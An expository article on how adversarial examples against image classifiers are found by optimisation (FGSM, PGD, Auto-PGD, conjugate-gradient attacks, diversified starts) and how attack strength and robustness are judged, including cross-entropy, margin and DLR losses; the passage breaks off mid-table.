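# How adversarial examples against image classifiers are optimised, and how attack strength is judged

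## The optimisation problem behind an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives it a different label after the pixels change by an amount that a person would hardly notice. Researchers find such images by optimisation. They choose a function that grows as the network comes closer to an error, and they search for the small pixel change that raises it most. This kind of search is called an attack. The standard way to measure a classifier's robustness is to attack it and count the images it still labels correctly. This count depends on both the classifier and the quality of the search.

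### From pixels to logits

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that takes such a list x and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

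p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This conversion never changes the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction.

Most attacks rely on the gradient with respect to the input. During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, a number that measures the network's error. An attacker runs the same algorithm but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. The result is one number for each pixel value, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value changes slightly. Computing these numbers takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

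### Norms and budgets

The perturbation, δ, is the change added to the image, and a norm measures its size. The budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. Four norms are in common use. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference budgets for three of them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The fourth, l0, has no established benchmark.

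| Norm | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many values change | none established | none established |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 |
| l2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| l-infinity | largest change to any one value | 8/255 | 4/255 |

Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. Budgets in different norms allow different perturbations, so robustness in one norm implies little about robustness in another. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 perturbation of 0.5 can move a single value across half the brightness range, which exceeds the l-infinity budget.

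The budgets are conventions. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a widely used leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopt thresholds from earlier literature because the true label should stay the same for every perturbation within them. They also accept that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness.

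### What the attacker knows

Norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final decision. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the resulting images transfer to the target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises earlier papers for using the same terms for different degrees of access.

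Robustness research mostly assumes white-box access, though few real attackers have it, because the aim is to find the worst case and full knowledge of the model permits the strongest attacks. For the same reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, tells evaluators to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Two forms of one problem

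An attacker wants to cause a wrong prediction and keep the perturbation small, but these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a problem with two objectives and sorts attacks by which objective they turn into a constraint.

A fixed-budget attack holds the size down and pushes towards the error. For an image x with true class y and a loss L that rises as the prediction gets worse, it solves:

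maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

A minimum-norm attack insists on the error and shrinks the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the prediction at x + δ differing from y, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

A fixed-budget attack tests whether an image has an adversarial example within one chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and those distances give the share of images that withstand the attack at each value of ε. If both problems were solved exactly, the results would agree, because an adversarial example exists within ε if and only if the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. Real attacks solve neither problem exactly, and the two types fail in different ways.

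Gradient methods cannot be applied directly to either problem. The attacker wants the prediction to be wrong, but a measure of whether it is wrong equals 0 on one side of the decision boundary and 1 on the other. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. Attacks instead optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is meant to increase as the image gets closer to being misclassified. Common choices are cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and margin losses, which compare the true class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

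Replacing the classification error with cross-entropy can lead an attack to select a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose that one perturbation leaves the true class of a CIFAR-10 image with probability 0.40 and spreads the remaining 0.60 evenly over the other nine classes. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the true class with 0.45 and gives the other 0.55 to a single rival class. The image is now misclassified, but the cross-entropy is 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that when a surrogate is an upper bound on the classification error, making it large does not guarantee any error, so one can expect, before running any experiment, that such attacks will overestimate robustness.

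### Where the methods came from

Gradient-based evasion predates the work on deep image classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Their attacker lowers the detector's score by gradient descent and, whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original file, projects the point back to the edge of the permitted region. They tested the attack with perfect knowledge of the detector and with limited knowledge, where the attacker trains a substitute on similar data. The descent can end in a flat region far from any real data, where the score is still above the detection threshold. To avoid this, they added a term that pulls the search towards regions full of legitimate files, though this requires larger changes to the original file.

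Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and posed the minimum-norm problem for images: find the smallest r, in l2 norm, for which the network assigns x + r to a chosen wrong class. They could not enforce that condition directly, so they moved it into the objective and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, chosen class)

with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of distortion, and an outer search over c looks for the smallest perturbation that still produces the chosen class. For the inner minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Neural network losses are not, so the result is an approximation.

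Szegedy and colleagues report that they found a close adversarial example for every network and every sample they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial examples are common near ordinary images, but random sampling almost never finds them.

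### The linear case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an account of why this happens, and it starts from a model simple enough to solve by hand. Take a linear score s(x) = w·x + b that is positive when the classifier is right. (With several classes, s is the true-class logit minus a rival's.) A perturbation changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i. Under an l-infinity budget each δ_i can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can treat every pixel value separately. The best choice is to move each one by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

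δ_i = −ε sign(w_i)

Each value then contributes −ε|w_i|, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁.

With 3,072 pixel values, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each value contributes very little. If all the weights have the same magnitude, choosing the signs at random typically changes the score by only about 0.017, in either direction, because the contributions mostly cancel. The ratio between the two changes is the square root of 3,072, about 55, and it grows with the size of the image. In the minimum-norm problem, an image with score s reaches the boundary at ε = s/‖w‖₁, so a score of 0.5 stays positive until ε reaches roughly 4/255. Pixels close to 0 or 1 have less room to move, which makes the true fall somewhat smaller, but moving each value as far as it can go is still the best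 strategy.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss J at the original image. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign is positive because the attacker now raises a loss instead of lowering a score. The method is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear model. At ε = 0.25, the error of a logistic regression classifier that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A non-linear network trained on MNIST had an error of 89.4% at the same ε.

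The linear argument breaks down for a non-linear network because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and some of its signs may have flipped a distance ε away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces a network's output passes through along a line and found more in the FGSM direction than in random directions, contrary to what the linear account assumes. Crossing many pieces need not bend the output much, so this result undermines the explanation more than the method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet experiment in which the error under FGSM stayed at around 63–69% while ε went from 2 to 32. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a good search should find many more successes when the budget grows sixteenfold. FGSM's single long step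 leaves most of that larger budget unexploited. The natural fix is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does.

### Adversarial training

An attack that takes little computation also made adversarial training practical, because this defence attacks the current network at every training step. It looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD as the training attack and argued that a network which resists PGD should resist any attack that uses only gradients. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In a sample of robust CIFAR-10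 models, *VanillaBench* (2026) found robust accuracy between 27% and 64% at l-infinity 8/255, and accuracy on unaltered images between 82% and 94%.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Goodfellow's 17.9% is an error rate against FGSM, the single-step attack also used in training. A better search might have broken many of the images that FGSM did not. Any error rate measured by attack can understate the model's worst-case error within the perturbation budget, but cannot overstate it. Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the network once on the altered image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the attack missed it. The linear model is an exception because the attacker can compute the exact optimum, so a failed attack proves robustness.

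True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing it for the usual norms is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. An attack instead gives an upper bound. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of those, robust accuracy is at most 50%. If another attack breaks 60 of the remaining 500, the bound drops to 44%, and a later attack that fails cannot raise it. Minimum-norm attacks can also overestimate robustness, because the distance they return is at least as large as the true minimum. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius, but according to Croce and colleagues these bounds are often far below the true value.

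Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, compare testing a defence with attacks to software testing, where passing every test does not show that a program is free of bugs. Comparisons between defences can also mislead. If the same attack leaves one classifier at 60% accuracy and another at 50%, the first may be more robust, or the attack may just be worse at finding adversarial examples for it.

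## Step sizes, momentum and starting points

An evaluator who runs PGD has to choose the number of steps, their size and the starting point. A poor choice of any of these can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

### Projected gradient descent

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit the attack to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) and to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Despite its name, the attack climbs, since raising a loss is the same as lowering its negative. Each iteration applies one update:

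xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η dₖ)

Here η is the step size, dₖ is a direction computed from the gradient of the loss at xₖ, and P is a projection that returns the point to the allowed set.

The direction is the one that would raise the loss most, for a move of a given size, if the loss were linear around xₖ. This direction of steepest ascent depends on the norm used to measure the move. Under an l-infinity budget, it is the sign of the gradient, for the same reason as in FGSM, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η. Under an l2 budget, it is the gradient divided by its Euclidean length, so pixel values with larger gradients move further.

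The projection is simple for both norms. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a colour value that starts at 100 may lie anywhere from 92 to 108, so if a step takes it to 111, the projection moves it back to 108. For l2, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction. In both cases, the attack also keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

A run can begin at the original image or at a random point within the budget. With random starts, the attacker can repeat the run, and an image counts as robust only if every repetition, or restart, fails. If a single run succeeds with probability p, r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ. When p is 0.1, ten runs all fail about 35% of the time. When p is 0.001, a hundred runs all fail about 90% of the time, and finding an adversarial example reliably takes thousands of runs.

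### Why a run falls short

Some runs fail because they have too few steps. No pixel value can change by more than the number of steps times η, so a short run with a small step may never reach the edge of the budget. The loss is usually still rising when such a run stops, and more iterations with the same settings will find more adversarial examples.

With a wrong step size, extra iterations may not help. If the step is too long, the attack repeatedly overshoots the maximum and the loss levels off early. A step that is too short makes slow progress and tends to end at the nearest local maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations against adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss plateaued after a few iterations for all but the smallest steps, which did not give better final results. They conclude that the number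 of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

A run with a sensible step size and plenty of iterations can still fail if it starts in a bad region. It climbs to a local maximum where the true class has the highest logit, and stays there. Either a new starting point or steps long enough to leave the region may help, which makes it hard to tell whether the start or the step size caused the failure.

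### Logit pairing

A family of defences from 2018 showed all of these problems together. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches an image with its attacked version, while clean logit pairing matches two unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

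Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, repeated the evaluation with other PGD settings. On MNIST they used an l-infinity budget of 76.5 levels out of 255. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels. Going from the original image to the edge of the budget takes 30 steps of that size, but crossing from one edge to the other takes 60. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then added restarts. Robust accuracy on 1,000 test images changed as follows.

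| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, using more and longer steps removed 31.6 points of apparent robustness, and adding restarts removed another 34. Step length and number of steps changed together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The adversarially trained network is a useful control because the same changes lowered its accuracy by only about seven points.

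Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of 10,000 restarts for single images on the clean-pairing network. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, above which the true class has a probability below 0.1. With ten classes, some other class must then have a higher probability, so the attack has succeeded. For some images, only a few starting points gave a loss above this threshold. An evaluator who ran the attack once, or even a hundred times, could easily have called such an image robust. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found many local maxima for the networks trained with logit pairing or squeezing.

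It is less clear whether adversarial logit pairing works. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it kept some robustness against the strongest attack, slightly more than adversarial training in some configurations. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether this robustness is real or another effect of the distorted loss. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they lowered the accuracy of a network released by Kannan's group from 31.8% to 3.6%. They also cite Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, who lowered the accuracy of another such network, trained on the full ImageNet, to 0.6%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, attributes that result to running PGD for enough steps, and notes that the loss surface was bumpy, with small gradients near the starting point.

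Up to 10,000 runs of 200 steps require up to two million gradient computations for one image. Few evaluators have enough compute to do this for every model, and searching over step sizes requires even more.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein cite the logit-pairing results as evidence that PGD depends heavily on its step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size based on how the run is progressing. They fixed all its other parameters in advance, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

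APGD adds momentum to the PGD update, which means that part of the previous move carries over into the next one:

zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η dₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Momentum damps reversals without changing consistent movement. Suppose a colour value rose by 4 levels in the last iteration, and the combined move is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the last move. If the new step would raise the value by another 4, the combined move is 3 + 1 = 4 levels. If the new step would lower it by 4, the combined move is −3 + 1 = −2 levels.

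The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the interval in which an l-infinity attack may move each value. It can shrink only at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later period is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. For a run of 100 iterations the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

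- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not shrink at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, at least 17 of the 22 updates must have raised the loss, or the first condition halves the step size. The other condition detects cycles. A run whose loss repeatedly rises over four updates and falls back on the fifth passes the 75% test with no lasting increase in the loss.

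After each halving, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Early in the run it explores the allowed set with long steps, and later it refines the best point found with shorter ones. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, a run of 100 iterations ends with a step size of ε/128. The checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 keeps its first step size for at least 220. In Croce and Hein's experiments, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss.

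They then compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison for cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, which divides the margin by another gap between logits. Momentum with a step of ε/4 was the best single PGD setting on most models. The accuracies below are averages over all models.

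| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions | Robust accuracy, best single PGD setting | Robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD's average gain over a well-chosen fixed step is modest, between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in APGD makes a larger difference, about 4.5 points. The number of models on which APGD did better is better evidence for the step rule. It usually beat the best of six fixed-step versions, and an evaluator would need six times as much computation to run all six on every model.

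On most of the models where APGD lost by a clear margin, PGD did best with the extreme step of 2ε. One is a CIFAR-10 defence that Zhang and Wang published in 2019. With cross-entropy and no momentum, PGD reduced its accuracy to 67.38% with a step of ε/10 and to 57.31% with a step of 2ε, while APGD reduced it to 62.03%. On most other models, 2ε was the worst of the three step sizes.

The geometry of the l-infinity budget helps to explain this. A step of 2ε carries a pixel value to the edge of its permitted interval or beyond, wherever it starts, and the projection leaves it at the edge. Without momentum, every iteration therefore lands on a corner of the allowed box, and the gradient there selects the next corner, so the attack no longer climbs the loss in the ordinary sense. Croce and Hein describe it as an "informed random search" and think these defences probably cause gradient masking,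 meaning that they reshape the loss so that local gradients mislead the attacker, although adversarial examples remain. Jumping between distant corners depends less on the shape of the loss near any one point. It is still a poor attack on such models. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes APGD, reduced the Zhang and Wang model's accuracy to 36.64%.

Some later attacks keep APGD's step rule and change other parts. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises up to eight surrogate losses together over a small set of perturbations, but takes its momentum update, checkpoints and conditions for halving the step size from APGD.

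### Conjugate gradients

An attack can also change the direction of each step. Steepest ascent does badly on ill-conditioned problems, where the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. On a long narrow ridge, it tends to zigzag and make little progress along the top. The conjugate gradient method, originally a way to solve linear equations, corrects for this by combining the current gradient with the previous search direction. It reaches the exact minimum of a convex quadratic function of n variables in at most n steps, if each step has the best possible length.

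Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adapted it into an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient, or ACG. With gₖ for the gradient at xₖ and yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ for its latest change, the search direction and the update are:

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ sₖ₋₁, where βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ₋₁) / (sₖ₋₁ · yₖ₋₁)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η sign(sₖ))

When βₖ is zero, this is an ordinary PGD step. ACG drops APGD's momentum term. It keeps APGD's checkpoints and conditions for halving the step size, because searching for the best step length at every iteration would need many extra forward passes. The classical guarantee does not hold for a neural network's loss, so the evidence for ACG is experimental.

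Yamamura and colleagues ran both attacks with the margin loss on 64 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With five restarts each, ACG caused more misclassifications than APGD on 63 of them. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the models. An iteration takes nearly the same time in both attacks. Most gains were small, between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 6.1 points, on a CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues, where robust accuracy was about 50.3% under APGD and 44.2% under ACG. Croce and Hein had already reduced that model's robust accuracy to 41.44% with AutoAttack, so ACG alone was still well short of the best known result.

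In the margin loss, the true class's highest-scoring rival can change as the attack alters the image. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once for 42.47% of images under ACG and for 1.36% under APGD. Among the images that ACG broke and APGD did not, ACG ended with a different rival class in 96.14% of cases. APGD had mostly targeted one wrong class from the start, and for these images another class was easier to reach.

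In an experiment on the Ding model, attacks that began with conjugate directions and switched to plain gradients once the step had shrunk to ε, or later, fooled the model on about 55.8% of images, as many as ACG itself. Attacks that began with plain gradients and switched to conjugate directions at the same point fooled it on 50.85%. Nearly all the benefit of conjugate directions therefore came from the early phase, when steps were longest. The experiment covered only one model, the one on which ACG had its largest advantage. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) later modified both the direction and the step size to control the distance between successive points. They report a stronger attack than ACG, particularly on ImageNet models.

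### Starting points that change the logits

Restarts also widen the search, but only if the starting points produce different classifier outputs. Uniform random noise barely varies the output. In the linear model, random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, and something similar seems to happen in deep networks. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured the average distance between the logits of different starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 model. It was 0.38 for uniform random starts, so the runs began with almost the same output even though their pixels differed.

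Their method, output-diversified initialisation, chooses a random direction in the space of logits instead. It draws one weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few PGD steps to maximise the weighted sum of the logits:

maximise w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K, within the budget

The attack itself then starts from the resulting point, and each restart draws new weights. One restart might push towards images that look more like ships and less like frogs, and another towards a different mixture. Two such steps increased the average distance between logits to 6.41, compared with 0.43 for two ordinary PGD steps from random starts, so the difference comes from the random direction rather than the additional steps.

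Tashiro and colleagues kept the amount of computation equal by removing two steps from the main attack, and gave both versions 20 restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On MNIST it fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. They suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear, in which case diverse pixels already produce fairly diverse logits.

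On the CIFAR-10 model, better starting points allowed PGD to slightly outperform attacks that used far more computation. An earlier, carefully tuned PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 44.51% with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, or 180,000 gradient computations per image. The diversified version reduced it to 44.45% with 20 restarts of 20 steps, or 400 computations. With 150 steps per restart, it reached 44.00%, slightly below the 44.03% of an attack that aimed separately at different wrong classes and also used 180,000 computations.

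### Whether the path predicts robustness

A PGD run produces a sequence of images, and the shape of that sequence might reveal something about the model that final accuracy does not. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examines this using three versions of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, at l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded one 20-step path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per version, and measured the loss, the step at which the prediction first became wrong, and the cosine similarity of successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

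The two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes from this that the loss along the path does not reliably indicate robustness. However, the reported paths come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. At that budget the robust accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%, and one would expect models that are about equally robust to have similar loss curves.

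The gradient measurements support the conclusion better. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 for the version trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the version trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally robust to the attack under study. Gradient stability evidently did not indicate how robust a model was.

Durgule finds that the step of first failure separates the models most clearly. However, this measure is closely tied to robust accuracy, because the images that never fail along the path are the ones the attack leaves correctly classified. It distinguishes the ordinary network, which usually failed at once, from the two adversarially trained versions. Those two differ less from each other at a budget of 0.1. Judging by their accuracies, about 85% of the images that one classifies correctly, and 89% for the other, remain correctly classified after the full attack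 with three restarts.

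## Cross-entropy, margin and logit-ratio losses

A gradient attack changes the image to increase a loss chosen by the evaluator, so a better step rule helps only if a higher loss means the image is closer to misclassification. Most attacks use one of three losses, which differ in how well they track the classifier's decision and in how they change when the logits become large.

### Three losses and their gradients

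In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Its gradient with respect to the pixels is:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the same gradient equals Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y). Each wrong class adds a term that moves the image towards that class and away from the true class, weighted by the wrong class's current probability.

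A high cross-entropy means only that the true class has a low probability. With K classes, the prediction must be right if that probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K. For ten classes, these limits correspond to losses of 0.69 and 2.30, and Mosbach and colleagues marked the second as a threshold. Between the limits, whether the prediction is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, which cross-entropy does not measure. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this uncertain range extends up to 6.91.

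If r is the true class's strongest rival, the margin loss is:

M = max z_i − z_y, with the maximum taken over the wrong classes

∇M = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whatever the other logits are. Its size is a less reliable guide to how far the image is from the decision boundary. Doubling every logit doubles the margin without moving the boundary, and the same margin can mean a short or long distance in pixel space, depending on how fast the logits change as the image changes.

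Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third-highest, it is:

DLR = M / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The sign is again correct, because the denominator is positive. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and with q = −DLR its gradient works out as:

∇DLR = [∇z_r − (1 − q) ∇z_y − q ∇z_(3)] / (z_y − z_(3))

The attack raises the rival class's logit and lowers the logits of the true class and the third-ranked class. Far from the decision boundary, q is close to 1 and most of the lowering is applied to the third-ranked class. As the rival's logit approaches the true class's, q approaches 0 and the attack direction becomes that of the margin loss.

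An attack can raise DLR by lowering the third class's logit, without bringing the image any closer to being misclassified. If the true class's logit leads its rival's by 0.4 and the third class's by 1, DLR is −0.4. If the lead over the third class then grows to 2, DLR rises to −0.2, although the lead over the rival is still 0.4.

For a run aimed at one wrong class t, Croce and Hein use a variant:

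targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The change in the denominator matters when the true class ranks first and t ranks third. With the original denominator, the loss would then equal −1 at every nearby point, so its gradient would be zero.

### A failed attack with the higher loss

Cross-entropy can rank a failed perturbation above a successful one in practice as well as in theory. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, with all ten logits for two altered versions of one image, both within an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The classifier labels one correctly and misclassifies the other.

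| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Highest wrong-class logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Third-highest logit | 0.314 | −0.371 |
| True-class probability | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest wrong-class probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Cross-entropy ranks the failed attack higher because the true class has a lower probability for that image. The margin is 1.036 − 1.438 = −0.402 for the failed attack and 3.367 − 2.864 = 0.503 for the successful one. Dividing these margins by the gaps between the largest and third-largest logits, 1.124 and 3.738 respectively, gives the DLR values. The margin and DLR losses both correctly rank the successful attack higher.

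The weights in the cross-entropy gradient help explain how a run ends up at such a point. On the failed image, the wrong classes have a combined probability of 69.75%, and the strongest rival has 20.24%. So only 29% of the weight goes to the class most likely to overtake the true one, and the rest goes to eight classes that are further behind. On the successful image, the leading wrong class gets 88% of the weight.

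Liu and colleagues call a failed result a high-loss non-adversarial example if its loss is higher than that of a successful attack on the same image. PGD alone cannot reveal these cases, because finding one requires a successful attack for comparison. They therefore adversarially trained six CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran PGD and three other attacks on them: Carlini–Wagner, FAB (a minimum-norm attack) and Jitter. For each image on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, they subtracted the cross-entropy of the successful result from that of PGD's failed one.

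For three of the classifiers, they report 173 to 215 such images in each comparison with another attack. The mean difference in loss was always positive, between 0.097 and 0.202. They put the overall rate at 1.5% to 3%.

A positive difference suggests that the objective caused the failure, because PGD reached a higher loss than the successful attack and still did not fool the classifier. However, the counts include every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded, and only the mean difference is published. Some of these images may be ordinary search failures, where PGD stopped at a lower loss. The method also cannot detect cases that every attack missed.

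Liu and colleagues also plotted the true-class probability for six images under random perturbations, along with its margin over the most probable other class. On three images, both quantities were lowest in the same region. On the other three, the regions differed, so an attack that minimised the true-class probability moved towards the wrong one.

Cross-entropy can still be useful. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, held to the same budget, both broke the same 54.71% of the images. PGD broke a further 1.84% that the Carlini–Wagner attack missed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 1.57% that PGD missed, so their totals were almost equal. The two attacks differ in more than their loss, so this comparison does not isolate the loss's effect.

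### Seven objectives from 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017) popularised the margin loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which compared seven objectives. Their attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen class t. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times one of the seven objectives.

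In the table, [a]₊ is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of it. Each maximum runs over all classes except t. The table omits constants that only shift an objective.

| | Objective to minimise | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross-entropy for class t, −log p_t | probabilities |
| 2 | [max p_i − p_t]₊ | probabilities |
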